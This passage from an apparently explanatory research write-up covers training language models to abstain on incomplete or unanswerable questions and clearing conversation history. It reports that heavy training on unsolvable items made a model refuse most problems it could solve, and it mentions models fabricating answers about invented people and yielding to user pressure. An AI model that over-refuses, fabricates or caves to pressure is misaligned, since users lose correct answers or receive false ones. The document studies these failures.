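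Qwen3-8B's rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Its accuracy on solvable mathematics problems given in pieces also rose, from 72.8% to 82.2%, so greater caution alone does not explain the extra abstentions.

The share of unsolvable conversations in training mattered a great deal. The table shows results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at different shares. Retained accuracy is the model's accuracy when a problem arrives in pieces, as a percentage of its accuracy when the problem arrives all at once.

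| Unsolvable conversations in training | Retained accuracy | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

When every training conversation had a solution, the model abstained less than it had before training. When one in ten was unsolvable, abstention almost tripled. When half were unsolvable, the model abstained so often that it failed most of the problems it could have solved. Li and colleagues suggest that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving the problems.

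These models had to notice that a problem was incomplete, not that they lacked knowledge. All the turns also concerned the same problem. For the athlete questions, a developer would build conversations in which the model answers questions about Serena Williams and Usain Bolt and abstains on a few invented names mixed in with them. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on such conversations.

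The training conversations would also have to vary. If every conversation that ended in an abstention also contained earlier ones, the model could learn to abstain only when it had recently done so. Some conversations should therefore contain only answered questions before the invented name appears. Others should contain many abstentions and end with a question the model can answer, to prevent it from abstaining out of habit. A few should supply a missing fact after the model has abstained, so that it learns to change its reply when it gets new information.

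### Asking again in a clean context

A system can also avoid the prefix by sending the question to the model again in a new conversation. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared this with telling a model to ignore what came before. In each test, a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew the claim. Deleting the history restored the original behaviour in all 14 pairings of seven small open models with two sets of questions. Retractions, instructions to ignore the earlier messages and requests to check the answer each did so in only 2 or 3.

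The perfect score is unsurprising because deleting the history leaves almost the same prompt the model saw at first. The failure of the instructions suggests that telling a model to disregard the forty athletes might not undo their effect, although a user's pressure about the same question is probably a stronger influence than unrelated facts. Milder changes to the history also worked fairly well. A neutral summary of the conversation restored the original behaviour in 11 cases, and a reconstruction of the facts in 12.

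Deleting only the model's earlier replies would preserve more of the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that earlier replies interfered with about 14% of turns in a sample of 150 real conversations, for example by repeating an invented fact about a novel. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that leaving out earlier replies recovers much of the accuracy lost by including them. In a conversation about athletes, this would remove the sports the model named and its run of answers, but keep the famous names. It would also keep any familiar material in a document the user supplied.

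Removing the earlier context makes false abstention more likely whenever that context was useful. "Which sport did Jordan play?" is ambiguous on its own but fairly clear after a discussion of the Chicago Bulls, and a question about a dog's dose can't be answered without the page that gives the dog's weight. Shnaidman's results show that a model can benefit from keeping its history if it also has good evidence. Adding trusted evidence to the full conversation raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%.

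A system could therefore ask the question with and without the prefix and compare the replies. If the model answers only with the prefix, the system would ask for the passage that supports the answer and abstain if there is none. A separate check would have to confirm that the passage is about the right person, since the model might cite a line saying that somebody else played ice hockey. This procedure is untested for abstention. The second request would take little compute because it contains only the question, but the procedure would not help with a model that already fabricates an answer about Orrelund without the prefix.
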